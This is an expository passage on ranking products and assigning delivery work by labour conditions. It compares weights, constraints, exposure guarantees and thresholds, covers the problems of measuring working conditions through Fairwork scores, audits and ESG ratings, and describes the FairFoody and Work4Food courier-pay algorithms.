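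The correspondence weakens further when the shop cannot show a mix of jackets. Suppose it has to choose one jacket for its home page for the whole month. To meet a requirement of 0.55, it must show B all the time, which costs 8 cents per display instead of 4. No single shadow price describes the cost of tightening the requirement, because raising it from 0.20 to 0.21 costs the full 8 cents, while raising it from 0.55 to 0.90 costs nothing more.

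Choices about people often involve a single place, since only one courier can deliver a given meal. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains that one list usually has too few good positions to share fairly, so researchers tend to measure exposure over many lists or choose among rankings at random. It adds that a list of job candidates may need to be fair every time. A good average across employers does little for an applicant whom one employer overlooks.

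A fixed weight can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose there is a fourth jacket, D, with an expected profit of $0.75 and a labour score of 0.5. It is on the Pareto frontier because A has a lower labour score and B and C earn less. Yet no weight puts D first. D overtakes A only when the weight exceeds 0.167, but B already beats D at any weight above 0.075. A shop that can show only one jacket and requires a labour score of at least 0.5 would choose D and earn 75 cents. If it tried to meet the same standard by adjusting the weight, it would end up with B and earn 72 cents.

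Mathematicians call a frontier with this kind of dent non-convex. *DARC* (2026), which concerns a choice among a finite set of candidate answers, calls the points that some weight can select "supported". *When Popularity Fails* (2026) warns of the same gap in recommendations that aim to be fair to less popular items. A formula that uses the largest shortfall from a target, instead of adding the terms up, can reach the points that no weight can select. Alternation can too, in a sense, because it fills in the dent. If the shop mixes A and B to get an average labour score of 0.5, it earns 76.6 cents per display, which is better than showing D.

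### Constraints on whole lists

Ranking fifty products also means choosing among separate options, and there are far too many possible orders to check one by one. Exact methods exist for such problems, but they can be too slow when someone is waiting for a page to load. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster approximation at Avito, a Russian classified advertising site.

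Avito's software reorders search results to raise the revenue from paid promotion, subject to seven constraints. These cover relevance, fraud, sellers with poor reputations and similar matters, with one extra constraint on the relevance of the top five results. Items count for less the lower they rank, with an item in fiftieth place counting about 22% as much as one in first. If the current order satisfies every constraint, the software swaps two neighbouring items to raise revenue. If the order breaks a constraint, it looks for a swap that helps fix the violation. It repeats this up to 750 times and keeps the best valid order it found.

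The jackets show how a repair works. Suppose the second place gets half as much attention from shoppers as the first, and the third gets a quarter as much. In the order A, B, C, the weighted labour scores add up to 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.80. If management requires at least 1.0, the software looks for adjacent jackets where the lower-ranked one has the better labour score. Only A and B qualify, and swapping them raises the total to 1.15 and lowers the weighted profit from $1.31 to $1.27.

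At Avito, the fastest exact solver took an average of 0.61 seconds for lists of fifty, while the site's limit is 0.05 seconds. In a replay of 27,000 past searches, the exact solution would have raised revenue by 4.1% and a faster approximation by 2.6%. Shirokovskikh and colleagues then tested the approximation for 14 days on about 56 million live searches, where it raised revenue by 2.0% (±0.4 percentage points). Computing time is therefore not a good reason to reject a labour constraint if the scores already exist.

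Avito, however, sets each limit at the level of the existing ranking, so the existing order always satisfies all of them. A labour constraint set this way would stop a search for revenue from lowering the labour total, but it would not require the improvement a labour advocate would want. A higher limit may be impossible to meet for some lists. For example, no order of the three jackets has a labour total above 1.25, so the shop would need a rule for what to do if management asked for 1.3. A weight avoids this problem because it always produces a ranking, although the result may be disappointing.

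### When demand changes

Suppose a cold spell raises the chance that a visitor buys jacket A from 0.10 to 0.12. A's expected profit rises to $0.96, and B now outranks A only if the weight is at least 0.343. A shop with a weight of 0.2 therefore switches from showing everyone B to showing everyone A. Its average labour score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, even though the weight has not changed.

With the required average of 0.55, the shop would keep showing A and B half the time each, but the cost would rise from 4 cents per display to 12. Choosing between a weight and a constraint is like choosing between a carbon tax and a cap on emissions. A weight limits how much the shop pays for each point of labour score, while a constraint guarantees the average score and lets the cost vary. Someone who thinks workers are owed decent conditions as a minimum will probably prefer the constraint, and a finance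 director may well prefer the weight.

YouTube has a way to keep the metric steady by changing the weight. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe software that finds the smallest weights that keep secondary metrics above set levels, called guardrails. It shows a small share of users random pairs of videos in prominent places and records how they respond. For any proposed set of weights, it calculates which video in each pair would rank higher and averages the metric over those videos. It repeats the search regularly, for example daily, and sets a weight to zero if the ranking would meet that guardrail without it. In the cold spell, such a system would raise the jacket shop's weight from 0.2 to just above 0.343.

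Chang and colleagues tested this on a version of YouTube's model that they had altered in a way known to reduce one property of the recommended videos. The metric for that property fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight, but by only 2.25% with the automatic weights. The estimates from random pairs predicted real changes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82 across 100 earlier experiments. The test suggests that a platform that is serious about a labour criterion should expect to keep adjusting its weight, because any change to the rest of the system can undo the weight's effect.

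A guardrail can also be a rule about launches, with no labour term in the ranking formula. Before the shop adopts a new version of its software, it tests the version on some visitors and measures the average labour score of what they see. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues describe a defensive practice, in which a team sets the largest fall in a criterion that it will allow other changes to cause. They also describe a more ambitious one, in which the team tracks the criterion as a main metric and favours changes that improve it.

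A launch rule is easy to introduce because it leaves the formula unchanged, but it acts only on the changes that engineers propose. If every proposal aims to raise sales, the rule can block some of them without ever producing a version that is better for workers. Stray and colleagues explain that when a change improves one metric and damages another, staff negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. How much a point on the labour metric counts then depends on that negotiation and can differ from one launch to the next.

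If each launch may reduce the labour score by 1% relative to the version before it, ten launches can reduce it by almost 10%. Measuring every version against a fixed baseline avoids this gradual decline.

### A minimum for every seller

Average exposure can look acceptable even when some producers get none. *FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known attempt to prevent this, an algorithm that guarantees every producer a minimum amount of exposure and lets the rest go to whichever producers customers like best. Patro and colleagues compare this guarantee to a minimum wage. They rejected equal exposure because it could make recommendations much worse and give producers less reason to improve.

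The first step is to work out how large the guarantee can be. With *m* customers and *k* places in each customer's list, there are *m* × *k* places to fill, so each of the *n* products can be guaranteed at most *m* × *k* / *n* places, rounded down. With four shoppers, two places each and the three jackets, the limit is 8 / 3, which rounds down to 2.

FairRec then makes two copies of each jacket, and the shoppers take turns receiving their favourite remaining jacket that they don't already have. Once the copies run out, a second phase fills the empty places with each shopper's favourite among the jackets they lack, with no limit on copies. Suppose all four shoppers prefer C, then A, then B, in line with the purchase probabilities.

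| Shopper | First jacket | Second jacket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B |
| 2 | C | B |
| 3 | A | C (second phase) |
| 4 | A | C (second phase) |

An ordinary recommender would have shown C and A to everyone and B to nobody. FairRec shows C four times, and A and B twice each.

The loss falls on shoppers 1 and 2. The chances of purchase in their lists add up to 0.20, against 0.22 for the other two, so they would prefer to swap. An allocation is envy-free if nobody wants to swap, but this is often impossible when items can't be divided. FairRec makes a slightly weaker guarantee, that removing one item from the other person's list would eliminate any envy. Without C, shopper 3's list is worth only 0.10, so shopper 1 no longer wants it.

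Some producers can miss the guaranteed minimum, because the first phase can stop early if the next shopper already has every product that still has copies left. Patro and colleagues prove that every producer still appears at least once and that at least *n* − *k* producers get the full minimum, where *n* is the number of producers and *k* is the number of places in each shopper's list. In their data on 855 New York businesses and 11,172 customers with twenty places each, the full minimum is 261 lists, and at least 835 businesses are certain to get it.

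A platform might want such a rule because, without one, many producers can get little exposure. When Patro and colleagues simulated ordinary lists of twenty with the same data, the less visible half of the businesses received 32% of all exposure with one way of scoring relevance and only 5% with another. For artists on the music service Last.fm, the figure was 11%. FairRec gave almost all producers their minimum exposure, and the lists remained nearly as relevant to customers. Part of this exposure came from popular producers, and the average loss of exposure across producers was as high as 20%.

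*Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the work, compares the guarantee with a formula that gives half its weight to relevance and half to a bonus for products with little exposure. The bonus did not secure the minimum, because a weighted sum does not require any particular seller to reach it. A method based on Lagrange multipliers brought most sellers close to the minimum but often left them just short.

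However, FairRec does nothing specifically for workers. Jacket B gained because it was unpopular, and would have gained just as much if its factory had been the worst of the three. In the shop that shows one jacket at a time, guaranteeing each seller a fifth of displays gives a lower profit and a lower labour score than the required average. This is because the guarantee gives displays to C, each of which earns 20 cents less than a display of A, while a display of B earns only 8 cents less and is better for workers.

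A platform could instead tie the guaranteed minimum exposure to the labour score, promising more to sellers with good working conditions and little or none to those with bad ones. Biswas and colleagues tested different minimums for different classes of producer, and gave the example of a higher minimum for highly rated producers.

### Exposure and income

Even a guarantee tied to labour scores would ensure only exposure, not workers' pay. FairRec counts every position in a list equally, so a seller could receive its whole minimum exposure in positions that few people look at. Patro and colleagues chose equal weighting as a simple starting point and left the effect of position to later work.

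The same exposure can also earn sellers different amounts of money. If the shop displays each jacket 1,000 times, it sells about 100 of A, 80 of B and 120 of C, so C's seller makes 50% more sales than B's. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) therefore treats exposure as a proxy for income and proposes measuring fairness in income directly. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that every provider benefits equally from the exposure of each item, regardless of what the provider needs.

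Sales income may be a close measure of pay for a musician who sells their own songs. It is a weaker measure for a machinist, because the factory owner decides how much of the extra revenue goes into wages. More orders might bring the machinist longer hours at the same rate, or nothing at all if the owner buys another machine. A platform that pays workers directly, as a delivery company does, can guarantee their earnings and has less need to use exposure as a substitute.

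### Exclusion below a threshold

Exclusion, the bluntest of the five methods, removes any item whose score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the shop drops jacket A and shows B, as it does with a weight of 0.2. But if A's margin rose from $8 to $80, its expected profit would be $8, and the weighted formula would put it first again. The threshold would still exclude it, because profit cannot offset a score that is too low.

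A threshold suits standards that a shop should not trade against money, such as a ban on forced labour, but it is less suited to the ordinary range of pay and conditions. Above the threshold, the labour score no longer affects the order, so B has no advantage over an equally profitable jacket with a score of 0.51. Below it, a jacket with a score of 0.49 gets the same treatment as one with 0.05. A shop can combine the methods by excluding the worst cases and using a weight or an average for the rest.

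The filter's place in the pipeline also affects how many products the ranking model can choose from. If the shop removes low-scoring products before the rough search for candidates, the search can return a full set of qualifying products. If it removes them afterwards, and 80 of 100 candidates fail, the ranking model has only 20 left.

A threshold also makes small scoring errors matter most near the cutoff. If an auditor scores a factory at 0.48 when the true figure is 0.52, the error changes the jacket's ranking score by less than a cent under a weight of 0.2, but removes the jacket from the shop under a threshold of 0.5.

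## Can working conditions be measured well enough to rank by?

In the previous section, every jacket had an accurate labour score. For a real shop to have such scores, someone has to decide what counts as good treatment, find evidence about each employer and reduce it to a number. Researchers call this operationalisation, turning an abstract value into something they can measure.

### What counts as good conditions

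"Worker benefits" can mean pay, hours, safety, insurance and leave, job security, or a voice in decisions at work. Each has at least two sensible measures, and the same employer can score well on one and badly on another.

| Component | One measure | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Workers earn the legal minimum | Workers earn a living wage |
| Hours | Average hours per week | How far ahead workers know their shifts |
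| Safety | Accidents that workers report | Hazards that an inspector finds |
| Insurance and leave | What the contract grants | What workers actually use |
| Security | Share of permanent contracts | Share of workers still there after a year |
| Voice | A union or works council exists | Complaints lead to changes |

Accident counts and leave policies can make working conditions look better than they are. A factory where people are afraid to report injuries will have few reported accidents, and a company can grant twenty days of leave but give the best shifts to workers who never take it.

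Even pay, which seems easy to measure, depends on which hours and costs are counted. Suppose a courier takes in €90 in a day, spends five hours delivering and two waiting for orders, and pays €14 for fuel and repairs. The legal minimum is €12 an hour, and a living wage, meaning enough for a decent life in that city, is €15. If only delivery time counts, the courier earns €18 an hour, which is above both. If waiting counts too, the figure is €12.86, above only the minimum. Subtracting costs as well brings it down to €10.86, below both. The living wage is itself an estimate that depends on assumptions about rent, household size and the number of earners.

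A company's score also depends on which workers it covers. Suppose a delivery company employs 200 couriers whose conditions score 0.8, while another 800 deliver for it through subcontractors under conditions that score 0.2. The company scores 0.8 if only employees count and 0.32 if all couriers do. If it moves 100 of its employees to subcontractors, the first score stays at 0.8 and the second falls to 0.26.

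Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, treat subcontracting in German food delivery as a current structural problem and would welcome a ban on it. Fairwork, a research project in Oxford and Berlin that scores labour platforms, holds the main company responsible for the subcontractors it uses, according to its *FAQ*. Subcontracted workers' conditions should therefore count towards a platform's score, but evidence about them is still hard to get. Patrick Feuerstein, who leads the project's German ratings, told Wahmkow (2026), in *Fairwork-Bericht zu Plattformunternehmen*, that all transparency disappears inside the subcontractors.

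### Validity and reliability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. An auditor could test this by visiting a factory twice in a month, sending two inspectors on the same day, or asking workers the same question in different words. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A delivery company's earnings log is very reliable, since anyone who adds up the same payments gets the same total, but it is a poor measure of what couriers earn if it leaves out fuel costs.

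Stray and colleagues list several kinds of validity, and three of them matter particularly for a labour score. A measure has content validity if it covers every important part of the concept, so a score for "working conditions" that contains only pay lacks it. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other accepted measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it captures something different from measures of other things. A labour score that rises mainly with company size, for example, may be measuring how many people the company employs to write reports.

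Stray and colleagues also list 31 values that recommender systems could serve, the last of which is "Labor". They describe it as meaningful work and note that job insecurity and unemployment harm people beyond the income they lose. Their example measure is a questionnaire, the Work and Meaning Inventory, and their example design change is to make sure users see recommendations for jobs they would want.

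This entry is about people looking for work. It does not cover the workers who make or deliver what is recommended, so it offers no way to rank products by those workers' conditions. The entry for environmental sustainability is closer to what such a ranking would need, because its example measure is the carbon footprint of individual products and its example design steers users towards climate-friendly options, but the list has no equivalent for labour. Stray and colleagues surveyed about forty people and reviewed earlier work, and found that meaningful work did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms, although they do not rule out promoting it.

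### What the item itself can show

Platforms already rank and remove posts by criteria as vague as hostility. Paid raters label a sample of posts, and a model learns from the labels and then scores every new post. A language model can often do the same job from a written definition. Both methods make mistakes, because raters disagree about what is hostile and the same caption can be a compliment with one picture and an insult with another. But most of the evidence is in the post or close to it, so a second reader can check the judgment.

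A typical product listing, by contrast, might describe a men's rain jacket in recycled polyester for $60 with two-day delivery, but nothing in it shows whether the factory pays overtime or locks its fire exits. A language model could guess from the price and the country of manufacture, but it would make the same guess for two factories on the same street that treat their staff differently. It would also underrate every good employer in a country where conditions are usually bad. A better model would not solve this, because the listing does not contain the information.

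The carbon experiment in the previous section could rely on a language model's estimates partly because a product's footprint depends a good deal on its type. Working conditions depend much more on the particular employer, so a labour criterion for products needs data from outside the listing.

A platform that ranks workers or assigns them jobs has its own records. It could also adapt a method that Stray and colleagues describe as common in the industry, in which a platform surveys a small share of users and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. A delivery company could ask a few hundred couriers whether they felt safe last week, then estimate the answer for the rest from their routes and hours. Stray and colleagues warn that such predictions are proxies and that the platform has to keep checking them against real answers. Couriers who suspect that complaining will lose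 them work may not answer honestly.

Software can extract only some working conditions from a job vacancy. These include the advertised pay, contract length and shift pattern, if the employer lists them, but software can't determine from the vacancy whether a hospital will cancel a nurse's leave every August.

### Fairwork's scores

Fairwork already publishes scores out of ten for platforms that organise gig work, with up to two points for each of five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform can earn the second point under a principle only after it has earned the first.

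Fairwork gathers evidence from documents, platform managers and workers. At each gig platform, it interviews six to ten workers, whom it finds by ordering a service, approaching couriers where they gather, or asking earlier interviewees for contacts. In Brazil, for example, it conducted 88 interviews for ten platforms in 2025. Fairwork says these interviews can show whether a problem exists but not how common it is. If a problem affected one worker in ten, eight interviews would have about a 43% chance of missing it, even with a random sample. Evidence from documents and managers reduces this risk, and reviewers from other country teams check the scores.

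Fairwork's *How can we measure whether gig work is fair work?* explains that the project scores all major platforms, including those that refuse to take part. Fairwork awards a point only when there is clear evidence that a platform meets the standard, so a missing point can mean either that the platform fails the standard or that the evidence was insufficient. This rule is sensible for a campaign to get platforms to disclose more, but a ranking formula based on these scores would treat a secretive platform and a bad one alike.

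Fairwork's scores for German platforms can change a lot in a year. Fairwork (2025) gave 4 points to Lieferando, which delivers restaurant meals, 3 to the grocery service Flink and 1 to the cleaning platform Helpling. Bolt, Uber, Uber Eats and Wolt got none. In the latest round, from June 2026, Fairwork (2026) found that only Flink could show that its workers earn the minimum wage after costs. Flink also provided evidence on conditions, contracts and management, while Helpling did so only on contracts. No platform provided enough evidence on collective representation.

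Lieferando, the leader a year earlier, is not among the platforms with evidence on any principle. Jaruszewski (2026), in *Keine fairen Arbeitsbedingungen bei Bolt, Wolt, Uber und Lieferando*, reports that conditions there had worsened, while conditions at Bolt, Wolt, Uber and Uber Eats had stayed equally poor. As subcontracting grows, the drop could reflect worse jobs, a new inability to produce evidence about them, or both. Either way, a ranking that still used the 2025 scores in July 2026 would have put the wrong company first. Fairwork treats its scores as valid for twelve months.

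Fairwork's scores can separate a good platform from the rest, but they can't put the rest in order because several tie at zero. Four German platforms scored zero in 2025. In the American round, ShiftMed scored 2 and Papa 1, and the team could not show that the platforms below them met any threshold, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report reveals best and worst practices in the platform economy*. Fairwork also warns against comparing scores across countries, because each national team applies its principles to local risks and minimum standards.

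The biggest limitation of Fairwork's scores for a recommender system is that they rate whole platforms. If Uber Eats added its own Fairwork score to the formula that ranks restaurants, every restaurant's score would rise by the same amount and the order would not change. The scores could help a price-comparison site or an app store, which chooses between platforms. Fairwork does not cover marketplaces for goods, such as eBay, or services that match people with employers, so it cannot help rank the machinist's shirt or the nurse's vacancy.

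### Audits, certificates and company reports

Social audits are the measure most closely tied to a particular product. An inspector visits a factory, compares payroll with time records, talks to workers and walks through the building. A certificate such as SA8000, which the polo shirts in the eBay auctions carried, means that a factory has passed an audit against a published standard.

An audit visit lasts a few days at most, and a factory that knows the date can prepare. The factory or its customer usually pays the auditor, who may lose business by being strict. Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, received SA8000 certification in August 2012. A few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. The case shows that a certificate can be wrong about the conditions it is supposed to guarantee, though one disaster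 can't establish how often that happens. Certificates are also of little use for ranking, because a factory that barely passed has the same one as a factory that passed easily.

Companies also publish their own figures on injuries, staff turnover and pay, which are easy to collect and can be detailed. However, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) point out in *Aggregate Confusion* that this reporting follows competing standards, many of them voluntary, and that companies have wide discretion over whether to report and what to include. A clothing brand can publish excellent figures for its head office and shops while leaving out the factories that supply it, and a workshop with thirty machinists probably publishes no figures at all.

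### Why professional raters disagree

A shop that needs a score quickly might buy an ESG rating. Rating agencies sell these mainly to investors, and they grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg and colleagues compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the 924 companies that all six covered.

A correlation of 1 means two raters agree completely, and 0 means their ratings are unrelated. Across pairs of agencies, the correlations for overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For the social part, the most relevant to workers, the average was 0.42. Credit ratings, by comparison, correlate at 0.99. A company in the top tenth of one agency's ratings could be below average in another's.

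We can use these correlations to estimate how often two raters disagree about which of two companies is better, which matters more for ranking. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 means that two raters disagree on 36% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if they tossed a coin. At the credit raters' correlation of 0.99, they would disagree on less than 5%.

To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much each category counted in each agency's overall rating. A simple weighted sum of the categories explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the ratings, so they could separate three reasons for the disagreement.

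Measuring the same thing in different ways explained 56% of the disagreement between the six agencies' ratings. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases workers bring. Refinitiv used 16 indicators for labour practices, while MSCI and S&P Global used one each. Differences in scope, where one agency covers something that another leaves out, explained 38%. All six had indicators for health and safety and for labour practices, but only two had one for unions. Differences in weights explained the remaining 6%.

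The agencies disagreed even about some plain facts. Whether a company has separate people as chair and chief executive is a matter of public record, yet the agencies' scores on this correlated at only 0.59. The researchers also found a halo effect, in which a company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with it in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. That is a problem for discriminant validity, because a good safety score may partly reflect a good impression of the company's climate policy.

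A shop that used only the labour part of a rating would probably get a noisier score than the full rating, because errors in different categories tend to cancel when an agency adds them up. The agencies' environmental ratings correlated at 0.53 overall, but only at 0.36 on water and 0.38 on energy.

The results were similar for 2017, with one agency left out. In later work, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) concluded that ESG scores contain some signal despite the noise, especially about the relationship with stock returns. But a score can help investors predict returns and still contain little information about a factory's wages. They also oppose requiring all agencies to use one standard rating, because it would lock in an imperfect measure, discourage research into better ones and give companies a single target to manipulate.

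Averaging several raters' scores is an easier remedy. With an average correlation of 0.42 between raters, the Spearman-Brown formula from psychological testing puts the reliability of a six-rater average at about 0.81. But the formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all six rely on the same company report, the average will have the same gaps as the report, and the raters' agreement will make the scores look more accurate than they are.

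### Combining the components

Even with perfect measurements, a shop has to combine the components. For example, seller X might score 0.9 on pay and 0.4 on safety, while seller Y scores 0.5 on pay and 0.9 on safety.

| Weights | Seller X | Seller Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 0.7, safety 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Pay 0.5, safety 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Pay 0.3, safety 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

X ranks above Y only when pay has a weight above about 0.56. The facts about the two sellers don't determine which should rank higher, so who chooses the weights is a political question as well as a technical one.

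A weighted sum also allows good pay to make up for dangerous work. If the shop instead scores each seller by its worst component, X gets 0.4 and Y gets 0.5, so Y ranks higher regardless of the relative importance of pay and safety. This method may suit basic protections better, but it ignores any improvement outside the weakest area. If Y doubled its wages, its overall score would rise only until safety became its lower component.

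The weights have a large effect here because the two sellers have opposite strengths. Among the ESG raters, measurement mattered far more than weights, and it can reverse the ranking in this example too. With the weights still at 0.7 for pay and 0.3 for safety, a second auditor who includes unpaid overtime might score X's pay at 0.6 instead of 0.9. X's total would then fall from 0.75 to 0.54, below Y's 0.62, so agreeing on the weights would not be enough to settle the ranking.

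Small differences between sellers' scores are therefore unlikely to mean much. Suppose each seller's final score is typically off by 0.15 in either direction, with independent, bell-shaped errors. If one seller is truly better by 0.1, the scores put the two in the right order only about 68% of the time. If the true gap is 0.4, the order is right about 97% of the time. A shop with data like this could reasonably sort sellers into a few broad bands, but the scores are too imprecise for a difference of 0.02 to decide who ranks first.

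### Sellers without a score

Many sellers will have no score at all, but the formula still needs a number for them. The largest agency in Berg and colleagues' data rated 9,662 companies, which is a lot for investors but far fewer than the number of sellers on a big marketplace.

A recommender could count a missing score as zero. Berg and colleagues did this for missing categories in their regressions, and noted that it assumes missing data mean poor performance. In the jacket shop example, jacket B ranked first when working conditions had a weight of 0.2. If B's factory has never been audited, B's total falls from 0.90 to 0.72, behind A and level with C, even though B's workers have the best conditions of the three.

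Such a rule is hardest on small firms, because an audit costs roughly as much for a small order as for a large one. At $2,000 a visit, a workshop that sells 400 jackets a year pays $5 a jacket, and a factory that sells 200,000 pays one cent.

Giving unrated sellers the average score has the opposite fault, because any seller with a below-average score gains by withholding it. Suppose jacket A's maker withholds its true score of 0.2. A then receives the average of B's and C's scores, 0.75, which raises its total to 0.95 and puts it first.

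The shop could instead pay for audits of a random sample of unrated sellers and give every unrated seller the sample's average score. If the average is 0.4, a seller who deserves 0.7 has a reason to get rated. As the better sellers get rated and leave the group, its average falls, which gives the next best a reason to do the same. This stops when an audit costs more than a seller would gain from a higher ranking, so small sellers would still need cheaper audits or someone else to pay for them.

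### From companies to products

Another problem is that ESG agencies rate companies, while a shop ranks products. Suppose a brand buys one jacket from a factory that deserves 0.9 and another from a factory that deserves 0.3, in equal numbers. If the company score is 0.6, both jackets get 0.6. With a weight of 0.2, the formula undervalues the first jacket by six cents and overvalues the second by the same amount. The second may well rank higher because its factory is cheaper and its margin is larger.

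A recommender that uses company scores can therefore move sales from one company to another, but it cannot favour the better factory within a company. Company scores are even less informative on a marketplace, where a trader may sell goods from dozens of brands and change suppliers every season. To link an audit to a particular jacket, the shop would have to know which factory made it. Some clothing brands already publish lists of their factories. A marketplace could ask sellers to name the factory for each product, but it would then have to check their answers.

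## What happens when pay or job prospects enter the algorithm?

A delivery company has its own records of couriers' work and pay, and a public employment service can see which vacancies people applied for and, often, who got the job. A shop, by contrast, has to find out from others how its suppliers treat their workers. Researchers have used the delivery and employment records to put couriers' earnings and job seekers' prospects directly into the algorithms, without an outside labour score.

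### Sharing out the orders

*FairFoody* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) used six days of records from a large food delivery company in three Indian cities. The records include the orders, the couriers' positions, each restaurant's typical cooking time, and traffic speeds on each road. The researchers first assigned the orders with FoodMatch, an earlier program that minimises delivery time and mostly sends the courier closest to the restaurant.

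Under FoodMatch, some couriers earned far more per logged-in hour than others. The main difference was location. In one city, the best-paid quarter of couriers mostly delivered in the west, where people ordered more, while the worst-paid quarter were more active in the east. Mealtimes did not explain the gap, because the best and worst earners worked similar times of day in two of the three cities, and in the third the worst earners were logged in more at lunch. These earnings are what couriers would have made under FoodMatch, which may differ from what the company paid them.

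FairFoody tries to even out these earnings. Gupta and colleagues considered giving every courier the same total income, or always giving the next order to whoever had earned least, but both ignore how long people work. Someone who had just logged in would get every order until they caught up with couriers who had been out all day. They chose instead to equalise this quantity:

hourly income = (driving time + 0.8 × waiting time at restaurants) / logged-in time

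Suppose a courier is logged in for 25 minutes, drives for 13 of them and waits at a restaurant for 2. The wait counts as 1.6 minutes of driving, so the courier's hourly income is 14.6 / 25 = 0.584, or 58.4% of what an hour of non-stop driving would pay.

The goal is to make the gap between the highest and lowest hourly income as small as possible. Finding the best assignment is impractical, because even with two couriers it can mean dividing a pile of jobs into two halves of exactly equal value, and no known method does this quickly for every large pile. FairFoody therefore uses an approximation. Every three minutes it collects the new orders, groups some that one courier could carry together, and gives each possible pairing of a courier with a group of orders a weight:

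weight = courier's hourly income after the delivery − lowest hourly income of any courier now

The algorithm then chooses the pairings with the smallest total weight. Suppose two couriers have each been logged in for four hours. The first has earned two hours' driving pay and the second has earned one. A new order would take the first courier half an hour and the second, who is further away, 45 minutes. Their hourly incomes after the delivery would be 2.5 / 4.5 = 0.56 and 1.75 / 4.75 = 0.37, so the second courier gets the order.

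Sending a more distant courier often doesn't make the customer wait longer, because the courier can ride while the restaurant cooks. In city B, the busiest of the three, cooking took about nine minutes on average, so a courier nine minutes away was typically as useful as one next door. A distance limit, set as a multiple of the distance to the nearest courier, stops the software from choosing someone much further away.

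The effect on individual couriers was large. In city B, a courier at the 95th percentile of income delivered 264 orders in six days under FoodMatch and 115 under FairFoody. For a courier at the 25th percentile, the number rose from 12 to 31. About three-quarters of couriers earned more than under their original allocation. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the rest were the more skilled couriers, whom the company might not want to lose. The average delay on their orders differed from other couriers' by only 11 to 68 seconds, depending on the city.

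### A guaranteed minimum

Equal incomes can still be too low to live on, so much of the same team built a second system, Work4Food, described in *Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022). It is designed to guarantee every courier at least the minimum wage for all the time they are logged in.

The promise takes the form of a work guarantee, *g*, which is the share of logged-in time that the platform undertakes to fill with paid work. Since couriers earn money only while working on an order, the platform sets the rate so that this much work is enough to earn the minimum wage:

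pay per hour worked = minimum wage / *g*

If a courier gets less work than the guarantee, the platform pays for the missing hours anyway:

top-up = pay per hour worked × (*g* × logged-in hours − hours worked)

Suppose the minimum wage is 100 an hour and *g* is 0.4, so the pay per hour worked is 250. A courier who logs in for 10 hours is guaranteed 4 hours' work. If they get only 3.5 hours, they earn 875 and a top-up of 125, which makes 1,000, the minimum wage for 10 hours. A courier who works 4.5 hours in the same shift earns 1,125 and gets no top-up.

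New York City's legal minimum pay for restaurant couriers uses a similar ratio. The formula uses an industry-wide utilisation rate and aims to pay couriers for all their time on the app, according to Krinsky's *Supplemental Affidavit*. The minimum was $21.44 an hour before tips in April 2025 (New York City, *Mayor Adams Announces Full Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers*, 2025).

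Top-ups change which courier is cheapest to send. If a courier is below the guarantee, the platform must pay for the missing time whether or not they work, so giving them an order costs nothing extra. Work4Food therefore weights each pairing of courier and order by the hours of work that would exceed the courier's guarantee so far. For a half-hour order, the weight is zero for a courier who has worked 3.5 of 4 guaranteed hours, and 0.5 for one who has already worked 4.5. If the order would take the first courier 45 minutes, only the last 15 count, and the weight is 0.25. The software adds FoodMatch's measure of delay to these weights to account for the customer, and picks the set of pairings with the lowest total.

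### The cheapest guarantee

The platform can choose any *g*, because the pay rate adjusts to maintain the minimum wage. Nair and colleagues prove that the platform's costs are lowest when *g* equals ω, the ratio of all couriers' working time to all their logged-in time. For example, suppose ten couriers each log in for 10 hours, the day's orders require 40 hours of work, and the minimum wage is again 100. Then ω is 0.4.

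| Guarantee *g* | Pay per hour worked | Pay for work | Top-ups | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 0.32 | 312.50 | 12,500 | 0 | 12,500 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

When *g* is below 0.4, there is enough work to meet every guarantee, so the platform pays no top-ups. The total is then 40 hours at a rate of 100 / *g*, which falls as *g* rises. Above 0.4, there is too little work to meet every guarantee, and no courier exceeds it. Each courier's pay and top-up add up to the minimum wage for their logged-in hours, so the total stays at 10,000 as *g* rises.

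So 0.4 is only the lowest of many equally cheap guarantees. Nair and colleagues prefer it because it divides the work more evenly. With *g* at 0.8, one courier could work eight hours and another none, and both would earn 1,000, whereas at 0.4 each has to work about four hours to earn that amount.

The proof assumes that the software meets every guarantee when there is enough work, and gives nobody more than the guarantee when there isn't. It also assumes that changing *g* does not change the total amount of work. Under these conditions, every courier earns exactly the minimum wage with the cheapest guarantee, so whether couriers earn a decent living depends on how high the government has set that wage.

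### Comparing the methods in one city

Nair and colleagues ran all three programs on the same stream of orders. In city B, about 13,400 couriers delivered 159,000 orders on an average day. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in income per logged-in hour. It is 0 if everyone earns the same and approaches 1 if one person earns everything.

| | FoodMatch (speed only) | FairFoody | Work4Food (*g* = ω) |
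|---|---|---|---|
| Average delivery time | 15.91 min | 16.08 min | 16.68 min |
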